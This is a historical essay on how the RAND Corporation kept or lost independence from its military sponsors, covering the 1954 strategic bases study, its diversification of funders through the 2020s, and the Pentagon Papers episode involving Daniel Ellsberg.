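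Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, asked instead how many bombers would be left if the Soviet Union attacked first. Bases close enough for American bombers to reach Soviet targets were also within range of Soviet bombers, which could arrive with little or no warning. If an attack destroyed the American bombers on the ground, the United States could not strike back, and a force that could survive only by attacking first was a fragile deterrent. Wohlstetter's team visited bases of the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, and brought in experts to work out how to protect the aircraft.

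The Air Force had asked RAND where to build new bases, but the team told it that many of its existing bases were a liability. The team recommended that the Air Force stop planning mainly for a first strike and build a force that could absorb an attack and then retaliate. That meant keeping bombers farther back or at home, protecting critical facilities against atomic attack, and giving up or hardening many overseas bases. The Air Force would also have to rely more on long-range bombers and tanker aircraft.

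The full report appeared in April 1954 as Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues' *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*. Two details on its opening page help explain how RAND could issue such a study. The page carries a notice that the report's views do not represent the official opinion of the Air Force, so the service could circulate it without agreeing to it. It also lists the office that monitored RAND's contract, the Directorate of Development Planning at Air Force headquarters. Strategic Air Command had the most to lose from the recommendations but did not manage the contract, so its generals could argue against the study but had no direct way to cut off the researchers' funding.

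Many officers did dislike it, and according to RAND's anniversary volume, the researchers made few friends by pressing their case so aggressively. RAND's analysts had several ways to reach the Air Force. They talked informally with the officers who did the work, briefed people at every level interested in their results, and sent formal recommendations to headquarters, where the deputy chief of staff for development passed them on for action. A determined team turned down by one office could take its charts to another.

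Another RAND team had a harder time getting heard. It questioned the "tripwire" strategy for defending Western Europe, under which a modest force would hold the line mainly to trigger a nuclear response. The researchers were then stuck in Paris for a week before the supreme allied commander reluctantly let them present their results in the European theater.

RAND continued the work despite resistance to the 1954 study. Its *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 interdependent measures to protect bombers based in the United States. The report was even more alarming than the 1954 study, warning that new Soviet bombers, future missiles, or both could destroy the planned bomber force at home as well as the forces overseas, because the aircraft were few and sat on soft, almost undefended targets. This was awkward for RAND too, since its earlier solution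 had included bringing the bombers home.

Accounts of the study's effect differ. Time reported in 1966 that the Pentagon had abandoned its vulnerable overseas bases after a RAND study and saved $1 billion a year, but gave no source for the figure. Invention & Technology credits Wohlstetter with making aerial refueling routine. James Digby, who worked at RAND for 40 years, recalled that the Air Force resisted the recommendations at first and came around later, for instance when Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the report, argued in about 1960 for moving the Atlas missile from an exposed launcher to an underground silo. Digby was writing for RAND's anniversary and had good reason to claim a quick success, so his account is more believable.

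The study greatly improved RAND's reputation and shaped how people remember the organization. Hounshell complains that historians have relied on the study so heavily that they resemble someone describing an elephant after examining its tail.

### Unwelcome aircraft and delayed reports

Missiles were a more basic threat to pilots than Paxson's cheap bombers, because a missile carries no crew. Augenstein made the case for them in a February 1954 report. Early missiles were too inaccurate to be worth much, even with atomic warheads. But it now looked as if hydrogen bombs would be lighter and far more powerful than planners had expected, so a near miss would be good enough. The von Neumann committee reached much the same conclusion, and the Air Force went ahead.

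The pilots' interests did not prevail here, partly because some of the generals had wanted missiles all along. Months before the war ended, Arnold had warned his top officers, all of them pilots, that the service could no longer be built and run around pilots. They listened in stunned silence. Although pilots had reason to worry about missiles, the Air Force as an institution benefited from them. Hounshell notes that RAND's research helped the service position itself to take command of the intercontinental missile program.

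RAND's later proposal for pilotless combat aircraft had no such appeal. When its researchers began promoting the idea in the 1970s, they called the machines "remotely piloted vehicles" to stress that somebody would still fly them from the ground. The name was meant to soften the message slightly without changing the finding, but it did not persuade the pilots. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who told the story in the anniversary volume, judged the idea to be at least 20 years ahead of its time.

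In the late 1950s, the Air Force's headquarters staff, known as the Air Staff, delayed the release of a set of RAND reports on limited nuclear war. Fritz Sallagar and his colleagues had used an imagined conflict in Iran to examine how such a war might begin and what it would mean for Air Force planning. At the time, most strategists thought only about an all-out exchange between the superpowers. The Air Staff eventually distributed the reports, and planners gradually accepted that they had to prepare for limited nuclear war. RAND's freedom to choose a subject evidently did not include control over when other people could read the findings, and a delay can matter almost as much as a ban if a decision is already under way.

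Some of the pressure came from inside RAND. In July 1958 Herman Kahn, still on its staff, issued a paper, "Why Shelters?", that argued strongly for protecting missile silos and bomber hangars. In his preface he implied that Larry Henderson, one of the research managers, was unhappy about the paper going outside the Air Force. Another colleague, George Clement, thought it "undesirable" on the whole. The paper came out despite this discomfort.

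Builder describes this discomfort as a general pattern. A researcher with a radical idea first had to get past skeptical colleagues, whose expertise the idea might devalue, and then past "a nervous management" that worried about challenging clients. The argument with the Air Force began only after that. Even in a book that RAND published to celebrate itself, Builder attributed its reputation for innovation more to a few stubborn people than to its research environment.

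If he was right, the well-known clashes make RAND look more independent than it was, because they involve the people who persisted. A cautious analyst who dropped a question after a quiet talk with a manager would have left no report for the Air Force to resist and no record for historians to find.

### Why RAND survived and the Army's office did not

The Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins began with many of RAND's advantages. In April 1946 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, urged the Army to contract out scientific work, and two years later it created the office, which was similar to RAND. It chose a university because it wanted good scientists and intellectual independence. The office had about 220 staff by 1952, slightly fewer than RAND had when it was incorporated. The Army and Johns Hopkins ended their partnership in 1961 over the office's director, Ellis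 Johnson, while RAND kept the Air Force as its main sponsor.

Part of the difference came from the terms each service set. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Air Force settled its internal disagreements about RAND at the start and gave it a structure for independent analysis. The Army never formed a clear idea of what its office was for, which allowed the long quarrel over how far its studies should go beyond supply. A RAND analyst accused of straying could point to a contract that covered nearly all of air warfare, while Johnson's staff had to argue that a subject was their business before they could defend their findings on it.

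The Army also kept its office closer. The office started at Fort McNair in Washington and later moved only to the suburb of Chevy Chase. The Army assigned it a senior officer, usually a colonel, with a small staff. His role was to advise, and there is no sign that he censored anyone. But the Army could more easily ask small favors of an office near headquarters, with Army staff attached, than of one in California.

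Good contract terms cannot fully explain RAND's independence, because a sponsor that dislikes the work can decline to renew even a generous contract. RAND also had powerful early supporters, including Arnold, who found its first funding. LeMay pushed the Atomic Energy Commission until it cleared RAND's analysts for nuclear secrets in 1947, and he approved the new economics and social science divisions that later employed Hitch and Brodie. But the Army's office had well-placed founders too, including Eisenhower, so early patronage does not explain the difference between the two very well. It explains even less about how RAND kept its freedom in the early 1960s against the wishes of the secretary of the Air Force.

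The findings' usefulness to the Air Force explains more. RAND annoyed many officers, but much of its advice helped the service win new missions or protect the ones it had. The satellite report helped it answer the Navy, and the missile work gave it a new weapon to command. Even Wohlstetter, who told the generals that their plans were dangerous, wanted them to buy tankers and protect their bombers, and he never suggested giving the nuclear mission to anyone else. Paxson's study offered the service less and failed to win its support. Szalai, whose dissertation examines how RAND's nuclear ideas took hold between 1948 and 1963, argues more generally that audiences tend to accept ideas that fit their beliefs and interests.

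The Army seems to have found its own office less valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the centers' lists of reports and concluded that the Army had little interest in applying operations research to weapons in combat. The background studies for the Army's Hawk air defense missile came from RAND, through the Air Force. Report titles are weak evidence of an institution's interests, but the Hawk studies at least suggest that the Army could manage without Johnson.

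If RAND was safe because its findings served the Air Force, the cases are little evidence of what would have happened to a study that recommended a smaller Air Force. Brodie came closest to such a study, but he presented his doubts together with the prospect of a much larger bomb.

The best evidence of RAND's bargaining power comes from 1962, when Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein it in. Congress was pressing him to cut back on defense consultants, and the Air Force and RAND were also at odds over RAND's work for the secretary of defense. Collbohm refused to compromise. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, told Zuckert that April that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to shut it down immediately. Golden wrote bitterly that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself the "callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest." He said he accepted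 the old terms "with a gun at our head."

The Army had faced a similar choice the year before and moved its researchers to a new corporation. Nothing in Golden's memo suggests he thought the Air Force could do the same with RAND.

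## Taking on more sponsors

RAND could defy Secretary Zuckert in 1962 because the Air Force needed its advice. That protection is uncertain, because a military service can hire its own analysts or lose interest. An adviser can also protect itself by taking on more sponsors, so that no single one supplies most of its revenue and none can end it by leaving.

If a sponsor halves its contract after a study it dislikes, a center that gets 95 percent of its income from that sponsor loses nearly half its budget and may have to close. With 22 percent of its income at stake, a center would lose 11 percent and probably have to lay off some staff, so its managers have less reason to soften the study.

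Having several sponsors protects individual analysts only if they can move between sponsors too. In the 1990s RAND kept about 600 professionals in six research departments that served all its centers, so an economist whose Air Force project ended could move to an Army or health study. A specialist in bomber bases presumably had fewer other projects to move to.

Having more sponsors also creates problems. A sponsor confides in an adviser partly because the adviser works for nobody else, and may say less once the adviser also serves a rival. New sponsors have their own interests, and when two sponsors disagree, the adviser has to decide whose come first.

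Losing access to Air Force leaders would have been a serious problem for RAND. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive who sat on its board, recalled in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) that RAND depended on their attention. Without it, he said, "there wasn't any way you could get the output implemented or considered."

### Working for the Air Force's boss

The Air Force suggested RAND's first outside contract, a small one with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, an internal Air Force study in 1952 declared that RAND should not represent more than one service, because the services compete for budgets, facilities and military responsibilities. An Air Force officer would hesitate to show a consultant the flaws in a bomber plan if the consultant was also helping the Navy argue for its aircraft carriers.

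In the late 1950s RAND began working directly for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian office that oversees the military services. In 1959 it also took on NASA and the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency as sponsors. That year the Air Force announced that it planned to freeze its support for RAND at the current dollar level. From then on RAND could grow only with other sponsors' money, and by 1961 it had added the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

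RAND's work for the secretary of defense's office was in one way more awkward for the Air Force than its work for the Navy, because the secretary could overrule the Air Force. Robert McNamara, who became secretary in January 1961, wanted to choose weapons by comparing their costs and effectiveness. RAND's economists had spent a decade working out how to do that. McNamara made Charles Hitch, the former head of RAND's economics department, his comptroller, and hired several other RAND researchers. The textbook Hitch had written with Roland McKean, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, became what Hounshell calls the operation manual for McNamara's changes.

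RAND also developed a budgeting system that McNamara required every service to use. It grouped spending by military purpose instead of by service, so officials could compare an Air Force bomber with a Navy missile submarine if both were meant to deter a Soviet attack. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson ordered the rest of the government to adopt the system.

The Air Force had paid for much of the research behind these methods, and its civilian superiors were now using them to question its requests. RAND was also doing major projects for the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, which did not always get along with the Air Force. Air Force officials felt that RAND had compromised what they saw as a lawyer-client relationship.

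They had a point, because anyone who advises both a client and the client's boss is in a difficult position, even if they keep every confidence. But the histories describe no case in which RAND passed Air Force secrets to McNamara's staff, and not all of RAND's economists favored control from the top. In 1958 one of them, Burton Klein, argued in *Fortune* that military research already suffered from too much direction and that it was a mistake to treat competition among the services as waste, an argument the services could have used against McNamara.

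The quarrel became a threat to RAND's budget when RAND did not support the Air Force's position on the B-70, a supersonic bomber that the Air Force badly wanted. In 1961 the Air Force cut RAND's budget in half, to $7 million. The money was restored before the Defense Department's budget went to Congress, but the Office of Technology Assessment does not explain who restored it. If it was McNamara's staff, then RAND's second customer had protected it from the Air Force, which would also have confirmed the Air Force's suspicions about RAND's loyalties.

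Later cuts lasted, and the number of RAND employees doing Air Force work fell from perhaps 900 of about 1,100 in 1963 to about 400 of about 1,000 ten years later. RAND's own 25-year history acknowledged that the Air Force had found RAND unresponsive. Until 1968, other agencies bought enough research to keep about 450 professionals in defense work, but that number had fallen to about 250 by the early 1970s.

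The Army was also turning away from its research centers, and they did much worse. The Research Analysis Corporation, which the Army had created in 1961 to get rid of Ellis Johnson, sold itself to a private company after the Army said it would stop supporting the corporation as a federally funded center. The Army also stopped supporting a center that studied guerrilla warfare and another that studied training. By September 1972 it sponsored no FFRDCs.

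This comparison is fairly good evidence for taking on more sponsors. RAND lost about half its Air Force work and kept nine-tenths of its staff, while the Army's own replacement for Johnson's office lost its place anyway. It isn't a perfect comparison, because the Air Force reduced its support over several years and never withdrew completely, which gave RAND time to find other customers.

### After Collbohm

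Franklin Collbohm broadened RAND's list of clients but kept most of its work military. During the 1960s the Air Force contract fell from 95 percent of RAND's budget to 68 percent, and the number of clients grew to more than a dozen. Yet Time reported in 1966 that Collbohm had directed 95 percent of RAND's brainpower into military research. The budget and brainpower figures measure different things, but together they suggest that most of the new money came from other parts of the defense establishment.

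Collbohm, an engineer from Douglas Aircraft, announced in 1966, at 59, that he would leave at the end of the year. *Time* presented this as a retirement. His successor, Henry Rowen, was an economist who had worked on the bomber-base study at RAND. Rowen had then spent more than five years in Washington, first as a deputy assistant secretary of defense and then at the Bureau of the Budget, while civilian officials were questioning the generals' plans. He said that RAND would remain important in defense planning, but that there was "a great need to get much better analysis done" on other public issues.

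RAND began domestic research in the early 1960s, with grants for subjects such as urban transportation. State and local governments and private foundations later became clients. Domestic research made up nearly a quarter of RAND's work by 1970 and half of it in the late 1970s, when Air Force work was shrinking. By the late 1980s its share had fallen back to about a quarter, partly because defense work outside the Air Force had grown.

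More clients meant more administration. Researchers made up 51 percent of RAND's staff in 1951, when it had two clients, but only 40 percent by 1963. The rest were support staff. RAND might have needed more accountants and managers anyway as it grew, but each new sponsor brought another contract to negotiate and more officials to keep informed.

Companies that wanted the same work also complained. A 1976 Pentagon review found that limits on defense spending at the centers had not kept up with inflation, so the centers had to cut staff or find other customers. Those that diversified had done well, but critics accused them of "poaching" work outside the area the government had reserved for them.

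### Three centers in one department

In 1984 RAND gained two more Pentagon FFRDCs. The Army's Arroyo Center had started a few years earlier at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran for NASA. Caltech's faculty urged the university to give up the center, and the Army's chief of staff asked RAND to take it. RAND and the Army wrote a new research agenda, and only 13 employees moved to RAND. The other center, the National Defense Research Institute, brought together studies that RAND was already doing for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and other defense agencies.

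RAND now had the Army as a sponsor alongside the Air Force, an arrangement the 1952 study had specifically opposed. It also depended much less on the Air Force than Aerospace did. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, in fiscal 1994 Aerospace got $363 million of its $379 million, or 96 percent, from the Pentagon, and its main customer was the Air Force. Project AIR FORCE brought in about $24 million of RAND's $108 million, or 22 percent. Without the Air Force, RAND would still have had about $84 million, but Aerospace would have had little reason to exist.

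The Air Force also had a stronger claim on Aerospace's assets than on RAND's. It had insisted that if Aerospace dissolved, its remaining assets would go to the government for the Air Force to dispose of. The RAND charter gives the Ford Foundation the power to direct RAND's assets to scientific, educational and charitable purposes.

RAND looks less independent if the Pentagon counts as one sponsor. The Arroyo Center brought in another $20 million and the National Defense Research Institute another $24 million, so the three centers together supplied 63 percent of RAND's revenue. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which also took in $108 million that year, got all of it from the Pentagon.

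The percentage that matters depends on who dislikes the study. If RAND concludes that an Air Force fighter is a bad buy, the Army has no reason to punish RAND and may even be pleased, since the two services compete for money. But if RAND concludes that the secretary of defense has the wrong strategy for a war, the sponsors of all three centers answer to the person it has criticized, so RAND effectively has one Pentagon sponsor with three contracts.

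The Pentagon's control over its centers makes it harder for one defense office to protect RAND when another turns against it. By the mid-1990s Congress limited total defense spending at the centers, and a single official, the director of defense research and engineering, divided the money among them. For fiscal 1995 the director allotted $24 million to Project AIR FORCE, $22.9 million to the National Defense Research Institute and $20.1 million to the Arroyo Center. An office that wanted work from a center it did not sponsor had to find the money and then persuade the sponsor to assign the work.

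The Pentagon also controls access to the classified information that all three centers need, as RAND learned after the 1971 leak of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Having the Army as a customer doesn't make RAND much more independent if the defense secretary's office can restrict the whole corporation's access to classified files.

Each new center also gave RAND another board of officials to satisfy. These boards set the general direction of the research and the size of the budget. In 1993, Project AIR FORCE's board consisted of 11 generals and two senior civilians, while senior civilians from the secretary's office ran the National Defense Research Institute's board. The institute also got about 30 percent of its budget in additional payments, usually from its board members' departments.

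According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the institute's sponsors now include the Office of the Secretary of War (the current name for the secretary of defense's office), the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marines, the commands that direct forces in operations, and various defense and intelligence agencies. These sponsors have different interests, so a study that annoys the Marines may be welcome elsewhere. But RAND also says the agenda of the division that runs the institute is aligned with the department's "evolving priorities," which the department's leaders set.

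Much of the money comes through large central contracts. According to the contracting news site GovConWire, Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative agency, gave the institute a contract in 2021 worth up to $417 million over five years. A more recent contract could reach about $985.6 million if the government uses every option, but the government committed no money when it awarded the first task order, so the Pentagon can decide later how much to buy.

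### MITRE's civilian agencies

MITRE began as a single center funded by the Air Force but later took on work from outside the Pentagon. It signed a contract with the British government in 1973, and by 1975 it spent 37 percent of its professional hours on nondefense work, compared with 46 percent at RAND.

In 1994 MITRE ran two FFRDCs, one for the Pentagon and one for the Federal Aviation Administration. It also had more than 50 other clients, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the General Services Administration, and some state and foreign governments. The Pentagon supplied about $450 million of its $590 million in funding, or 76 percent. The Air Force accounted for a little under two-fifths of MITRE's work, since about three-quarters of the work took place in the defense center and about half of that was for the Air Force.

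Running five civilian centers protects MITRE as a corporation more than it protects any one center. If aviation officials dislike a finding about air traffic control, they can still threaten the center that produced it. MITRE would survive losing that center and might find other jobs for its engineers, but it could not replace the Federal Aviation Administration as a sponsor, because no other agency runs the nation's air traffic control.

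Aerospace had less freedom than MITRE to take on other sponsors. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird encouraged it and the other defense centers to take on more civilian projects, partly because members of Congress wanted military technology to help with domestic problems. Aerospace's civilian work peaked in the early 1970s at no more than 20 percent of its business. After the 1976 review, the Pentagon told Aerospace to give up that work, and by 1994 nondefense projects made up less than 5 percent of its effort. A center can reduce its dependence on one sponsor only as far as that sponsor and the limits on outside work allow.

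### RAND's funders in the 2020s

The Air Force is now one of several large customers at RAND. The percentages below for 1994 and earlier come from the Office of Technology Assessment's figures. The 2022 percentage comes from InfluenceWatch, a conservative guide to advocacy groups and think tanks, which took its numbers from RAND.

| Period | Air Force share of RAND | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Before RAND diversified | 95% | Budget |
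| During the 1960s | 68% | Budget |
| 1973 | About 40% | Staff |
| Fiscal 1992 | 24% | Revenue |
| Fiscal 1994 | 22% | Revenue |
| Fiscal 2022 | 13% | Revenue |

The Air Force's share of RAND's revenue last fell because RAND's other revenue grew faster, not because the Air Force cut its spending. The Air Force paid RAND $47.4 million in fiscal 2022, about twice as much as in 1994, which roughly matches inflation. RAND's total revenue more than tripled over the same period, to $356.2 million.

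Much of the growth came from civilian departments. In fiscal 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies paid RAND $55.7 million, and the Department of Homeland Security paid $54.3 million, each more than the Air Force paid. The Army paid $41.8 million, and the defense secretary's office and other national security agencies paid $62.1 million. Together with the Air Force, they supplied about 42 percent of RAND's revenue, well below the Pentagon's 63 percent in 1994.

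Funding from civilian agencies gives a research center good protection against the Pentagon but little against the White House. A defense secretary could threaten less than half of RAND's income, but a president could threaten the roughly 77 percent that came from all federal agencies together.

RAND's *How We're Funded* now lists total revenue of $469.7 million from more than 380 funders, including $82.1 million from the defense secretary's office and other national security agencies and $72.6 million from health agencies. Defense still makes up most of RAND's direct business with the federal government. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of government contractors, lists RAND with $262.9 million in revenue, 65 percent of it from defense.

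RAND chose many of its own subjects in its early years, but it now says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics and questions. It also says that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. Both statements can be true, since a funder can choose the question without dictating the answer. But an organization with hundreds of funders may still neglect questions that none of them wants to ask.

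RAND says it uses philanthropic gifts for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients. For a long time, RAND received little of this money. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, a 2020 article, put philanthropic contributions at only $9.9 million of RAND's revenue, when RAND was starting a campaign to raise $400 million.

Since then RAND has found one very large donor. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile that draws on tax filings, lists nine grants worth $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That was almost four-fifths of the $50 million in grants it lists for RAND from 2020 through 2024. The next largest source, Columbia University, gave $3 million.

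The Good Ventures grants averaged just under $20 million a year, about 5 percent of RAND's revenue, so RAND could survive without them. But the foundation could have much more influence over the work it pays for. A RAND team that depends on these grants has one main sponsor, and its members may hesitate to disappoint Good Ventures for the same reason an Aerospace engineer may hesitate to disappoint the Air Force.

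## Access to secrets as the sponsor's lever: the Pentagon Papers and RAND

A research center that loses a customer can look for another, but only the government can give it classified documents. RAND's defense analysts needed to know what American weapons could do, what the intelligence agencies believed and what the generals were planning. Without that information, they would have had only the newspapers and published books available to any professor, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to pay them.

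The Defense Department decided how contractors had to handle this material. In 1973 trial testimony reproduced in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*, RAND's security officer said his job was to turn the department's Industrial Security Manual into procedures for RAND. New employees signed a statement acknowledging they could lose their clearances if they broke the rules. RAND also needed its own clearance to do any classified defense work, whichever office was paying.

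A sponsor can also take away access much faster than money. When the Air Force halved RAND's budget in 1961, there was time to restore the money before the budget went to Congress. Ending a contract means stopping studies under way, settling bills and usually defending the decision. Withdrawing a clearance takes a single order, and officials can cite security without discussing the quality of the research. In 1971 RAND learned how serious this threat was, after Daniel Ellsberg, who had recently left its staff, gave *The New York Times* a secret history of the Vietnam War that he had copied from RAND's files.

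### How the study reached RAND

In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for an "encyclopedic and objective" history of how the United States became involved in Vietnam. Morton Halperin, the Pentagon official who supervised the project, testified that the planners expected six or eight people to finish it in three or four months. It eventually involved 36 researchers and analysts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*, and lasted until early 1969. They produced 47 volumes totaling about 7,000 pages. Several of the researchers and analysts came from RAND, including Ellsberg, who had first joined it in 1958 and later spent two years in Saigon for the State Department.

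McNamara's military assistant told Halperin to reveal the study's existence only to people who had to know. That ruled out most officials in the Pentagon, as well as the State Department, the White House and Congress.

As the Johnson administration ended, Halperin and two colleagues, Paul Warnke and Leslie Gelb, expected to lose their jobs and wanted somewhere to keep their papers, including a copy of the study. In December 1968 or early January 1969, Halperin called Henry Rowen, RAND's president, who agreed to store them in a top secret safe in RAND's Washington office.

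They also agreed to keep the papers out of RAND's normal system for controlling top secret documents. In the testimony that Famous Trials reproduces, Halperin said he did not want RAND's security officers deciding who could read the papers. He also worried that the Air Force and Defense Department officials who monitored RAND might learn that the study existed by inspecting RAND's inventories.

RAND was therefore storing one of the government's most closely held documents as a favor to three departing officials and hiding it from its sponsors' monitors. The security officer testified that, as far as he knew, nobody at RAND had entered the volumes in the top secret register, given them control numbers or assigned them to a Pentagon contract. He could name only one requirement in RAND's manual that it had followed, which was proper storage.

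RAND had good reason to help senior officials that winter. Henry Kissinger, President-elect Richard Nixon's newly chosen national security adviser, asked Rowen for a study of the options in Vietnam. Ellsberg, who led the study, recalled it as RAND's first real chance to work directly for the White House. Kissinger accepted him but worried about his discretion, because Ellsberg had been so frank with him in Saigon. Kissinger, then an outside consultant, had valued that frankness.

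A few weeks later Rowen asked Halperin to let Ellsberg read the whole history for a Pentagon-funded project on the lessons of Vietnam. Halperin consulted Warnke and Gelb and refused. Rowen asked again, arguing that RAND was storing the volumes for them and had made no other request, and Halperin and Gelb agreed. On March 3, 1969, Ellsberg signed a receipt for five of the documents, promising not to reproduce them. Halperin let him take the study to Santa Monica, as long as it stayed outside RAND's control system there too.

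### Six analysts write to the newspapers

RAND let Ellsberg criticize the war to some extent. It published his paper *Some Lessons from Failure in Vietnam* (1969), which accused the American bureaucracy of denying and disguising its failures. But that autumn he and five colleagues, Melvin Gurtov, Oleg Hoeffding, Arnold Horelick, Konrad Kellen and Paul Langer, decided to write to *The New York Times*. They wanted the United States to withdraw all its forces within a year, whatever the governments in Hanoi and Saigon did.

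This account relies heavily on Ellsberg's recollections, written some thirty years later. The six agreed to show the letter to Rowen first. They doubted that he could forbid private individuals to write to a newspaper, but he could cut off their access to classified information or threaten to fire them. Kellen thought they could not send it without Rowen's approval.

They brought Rowen the letter on October 8, 1969, typed on plain paper. He warned them that it would cause trouble with RAND's sponsors and then asked why it wasn't on RAND letterhead. Reporters would find out where they worked, he said, and RAND would look as though it had something to hide. He also thought the letter would show that RAND encouraged diverse views. He asked only for a sentence saying that the six were not speaking for RAND.

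Fred Iklé, who ran the social science department and supervised four of the signers, took it much worse. He thought a letter to a newspaper was a useless way to influence policy when RAND's analysts could talk to officials in secret. He suggested instead sending a top secret letter to the head of Strategic Air Command, pointing out that the war was taking money from his budget for new equipment. This closely resembled the method that had worked for RAND in the 1950s, when its analysts persuaded generals by appealing to the Air Force's interests.

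*The New York Times* ran a story about the letter on October 9, and *The Washington Post* printed the full text three days later. About 70 of RAND's roughly 500 professionals sent memos to the six signers. Nearly all the memos were hostile, but hardly any disputed the case for withdrawal, and many of the writers said they opposed the war too. They worried mostly about RAND's contracts and their own salaries. One told the signers that they could risk their own jobs but "do not have the right to lay mine there as well."

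*Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) discusses a history of RAND's Vietnam work that draws on interviews with many of the people involved. The history confirms much of this picture. Colleagues accused the six of endangering RAND's Air Force funding and compared RAND's duty to the government with a lawyer's duty to a client, the same comparison Air Force officials had made when RAND began working for McNamara. Four other analysts wrote a public letter opposing a quick withdrawal. According to Gurtov, RAND had tolerated dissent as long as it stayed "within the boundaries of secrecy and privacy."

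Those boundaries had been looser for some people than for others. Ben Bagdikian, a journalist on leave from *The Washington Post* for two years at RAND, wrote a memo defending the six. He said that influential staff members had often asked him to help publish their views, which almost always favored developing weapons. RAND's analysts evidently objected less to publicity when the sponsors were likely to welcome it.

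A member of Congress proposed deleting RAND's contract from the defense budget, but the proposal failed. The signers had more to fear from their own managers. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee invited Ellsberg to testify, the head of his department asked him to resign first. He refused, and Rowen told him to stay because his departure would look bad for RAND. Gurtov had no future in the department, Iklé told him, and he left about a year and a half later. Kellen recalled that the others had barely kept their jobs.

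It is less clear how much of the pressure came from Rowen. In a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, one of the signers said that RAND's leadership, including Rowen, had pressed some of them to resign. Ellsberg remembered Rowen as his protector, but the two were close friends, so he may not have seen how Rowen treated the others.

### Ellsberg copies the study

Ellsberg started copying the Pentagon's history on October 1, a week before the six went to see Rowen, and continued while his colleagues argued about the letter. He took volumes out of RAND in a briefcase and photocopied them at night in an office belonging to Lynda Sinay, who had never held a RAND clearance. Anthony Russo, whose consulting work for RAND had ended in August, helped him. They cut the words "Top Secret" off the tops and bottoms of the pages so that a commercial copy shop could make more copies without noticing that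 the pages were classified.

RAND's normal controls might not have stopped a trusted analyst from copying documents at night, but they would have created a clearer record of what he had taken, and the government's monitors might have asked why RAND had the study. The unusual storage arrangement kept the study secret from most of the government but also made Ellsberg's theft easier to overlook.

In November 1969 Ellsberg gave part of the study to Senator J. William Fulbright, hoping for public hearings. He left RAND in 1970 and later gave the study to *The New York Times*, which began publishing it on June 13, 1971.

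### RAND's clearance and its president

Newton Minow, a lawyer, had become chairman of RAND's board only weeks earlier. Four decades later, in *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand when the Pentagon Papers came out*, he recalled that in the next few days the Defense Department announced it was canceling RAND's security clearance, which could have shut the corporation down.

Minow went to Washington to see David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense. He passed on greetings from William Hewlett, a RAND trustee who had founded Hewlett-Packard with Packard. He then said he would hold a news conference the next morning to explain that the Defense Department had sent Ellsberg to RAND and given him his top secret clearance. Packard consulted a lawyer, told Minow that the president had directly ordered the cancellation, and asked for a few days to renew RAND's clearance. Minow called off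 the news conference, and Packard renewed the clearance as promised.

If this account is right, RAND's growing list of sponsors gave it little immediate protection. The Air Force, the secretary of defense's office and the Pentagon's other agencies all answered to Nixon, so none of them could overrule the order. RAND could have continued its domestic research, which was only about a quarter of its work. In a contract dispute with the Air Force, it could have continued a much larger share.

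Minow's story also shows how hard it is for a sponsor to use this power for long. Canceling RAND's clearance interrupted studies the Pentagon had already paid for, and a public argument would have drawn attention to the officials who had sent the history to RAND outside the usual controls. Minow had an unusually good introduction to Packard, and he tells the story with himself as the rescuer. The cancellation may also have been narrower than he remembered. Grimes (2015), in *Henry S. Rowen, 90, RAND Chief Who Quit in Pentagon Papers Case*, describes the trouble at RAND but does not mention a canceled clearance, and says that Rowen, not the Pentagon, had brought Ellsberg back to RAND.

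Military officers also went to RAND's offices in Santa Monica and Washington to take back the copies of the study held there, and a security investigation followed, according to *Document of the Month* (Williams, 2019), an account by the Defense Logistics Agency's historian.

Rowen announced his resignation in November 1971, five months after publication. Grimes explains that some of RAND's military clients and board members already disliked his emphasis on social policy, and the leak ended their tolerance of him. Ellsberg thought his friend had essentially lost his job because of the leak, after surviving the anger over the letter. Ellsberg had told Rowen nothing about the copying so that Rowen could truthfully deny knowing about it.

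Donald Rice, an official from the White House budget office, became RAND's president in 1972. Rowen's expansion into domestic research continued under Rice, so the leak was probably a more important reason for Rowen's departure than any wish by the board to stop that expansion. Rice ran RAND until 1989, when he became secretary of the Air Force, which suggests that the quarrel did not permanently damage RAND's standing with the military.

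RAND's income from defense was falling before the leak, and it is hard to find a sudden loss afterward. The available figures measure slightly different things:

| Year | Share of RAND's work | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | More than 90% for the Defense Department, Air Force and NASA | Contracts |
| 1969 | 76% for the Defense Department | Work, as *The New York Times* reported it |
| 1975 | 54% on defense | Professional hours |

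Even allowing for NASA's part of the 1967 figure, these numbers look more like a long decline than a punishment for the leak. RAND's total staff fell only slightly between 1963 and 1973, even as its Air Force work shrank. The wind-down of the war was also reducing demand for RAND's research, and RAND had closed its main Saigon office in late 1968.

RAND kept its most important Air Force contract, Project RAND, which continued until 1976 and then became Project AIR FORCE.

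### Useful to its sponsors, or more careful with them

RAND may have survived because the government still needed it and it had enough customers to get through a bad period. The Air Force kept buying its research, and domestic clients gave some employees other work while the defense business shrank. This explains the years after 1971 better than the first few days, when Minow's connections and the Pentagon's embarrassment seem to have mattered more.

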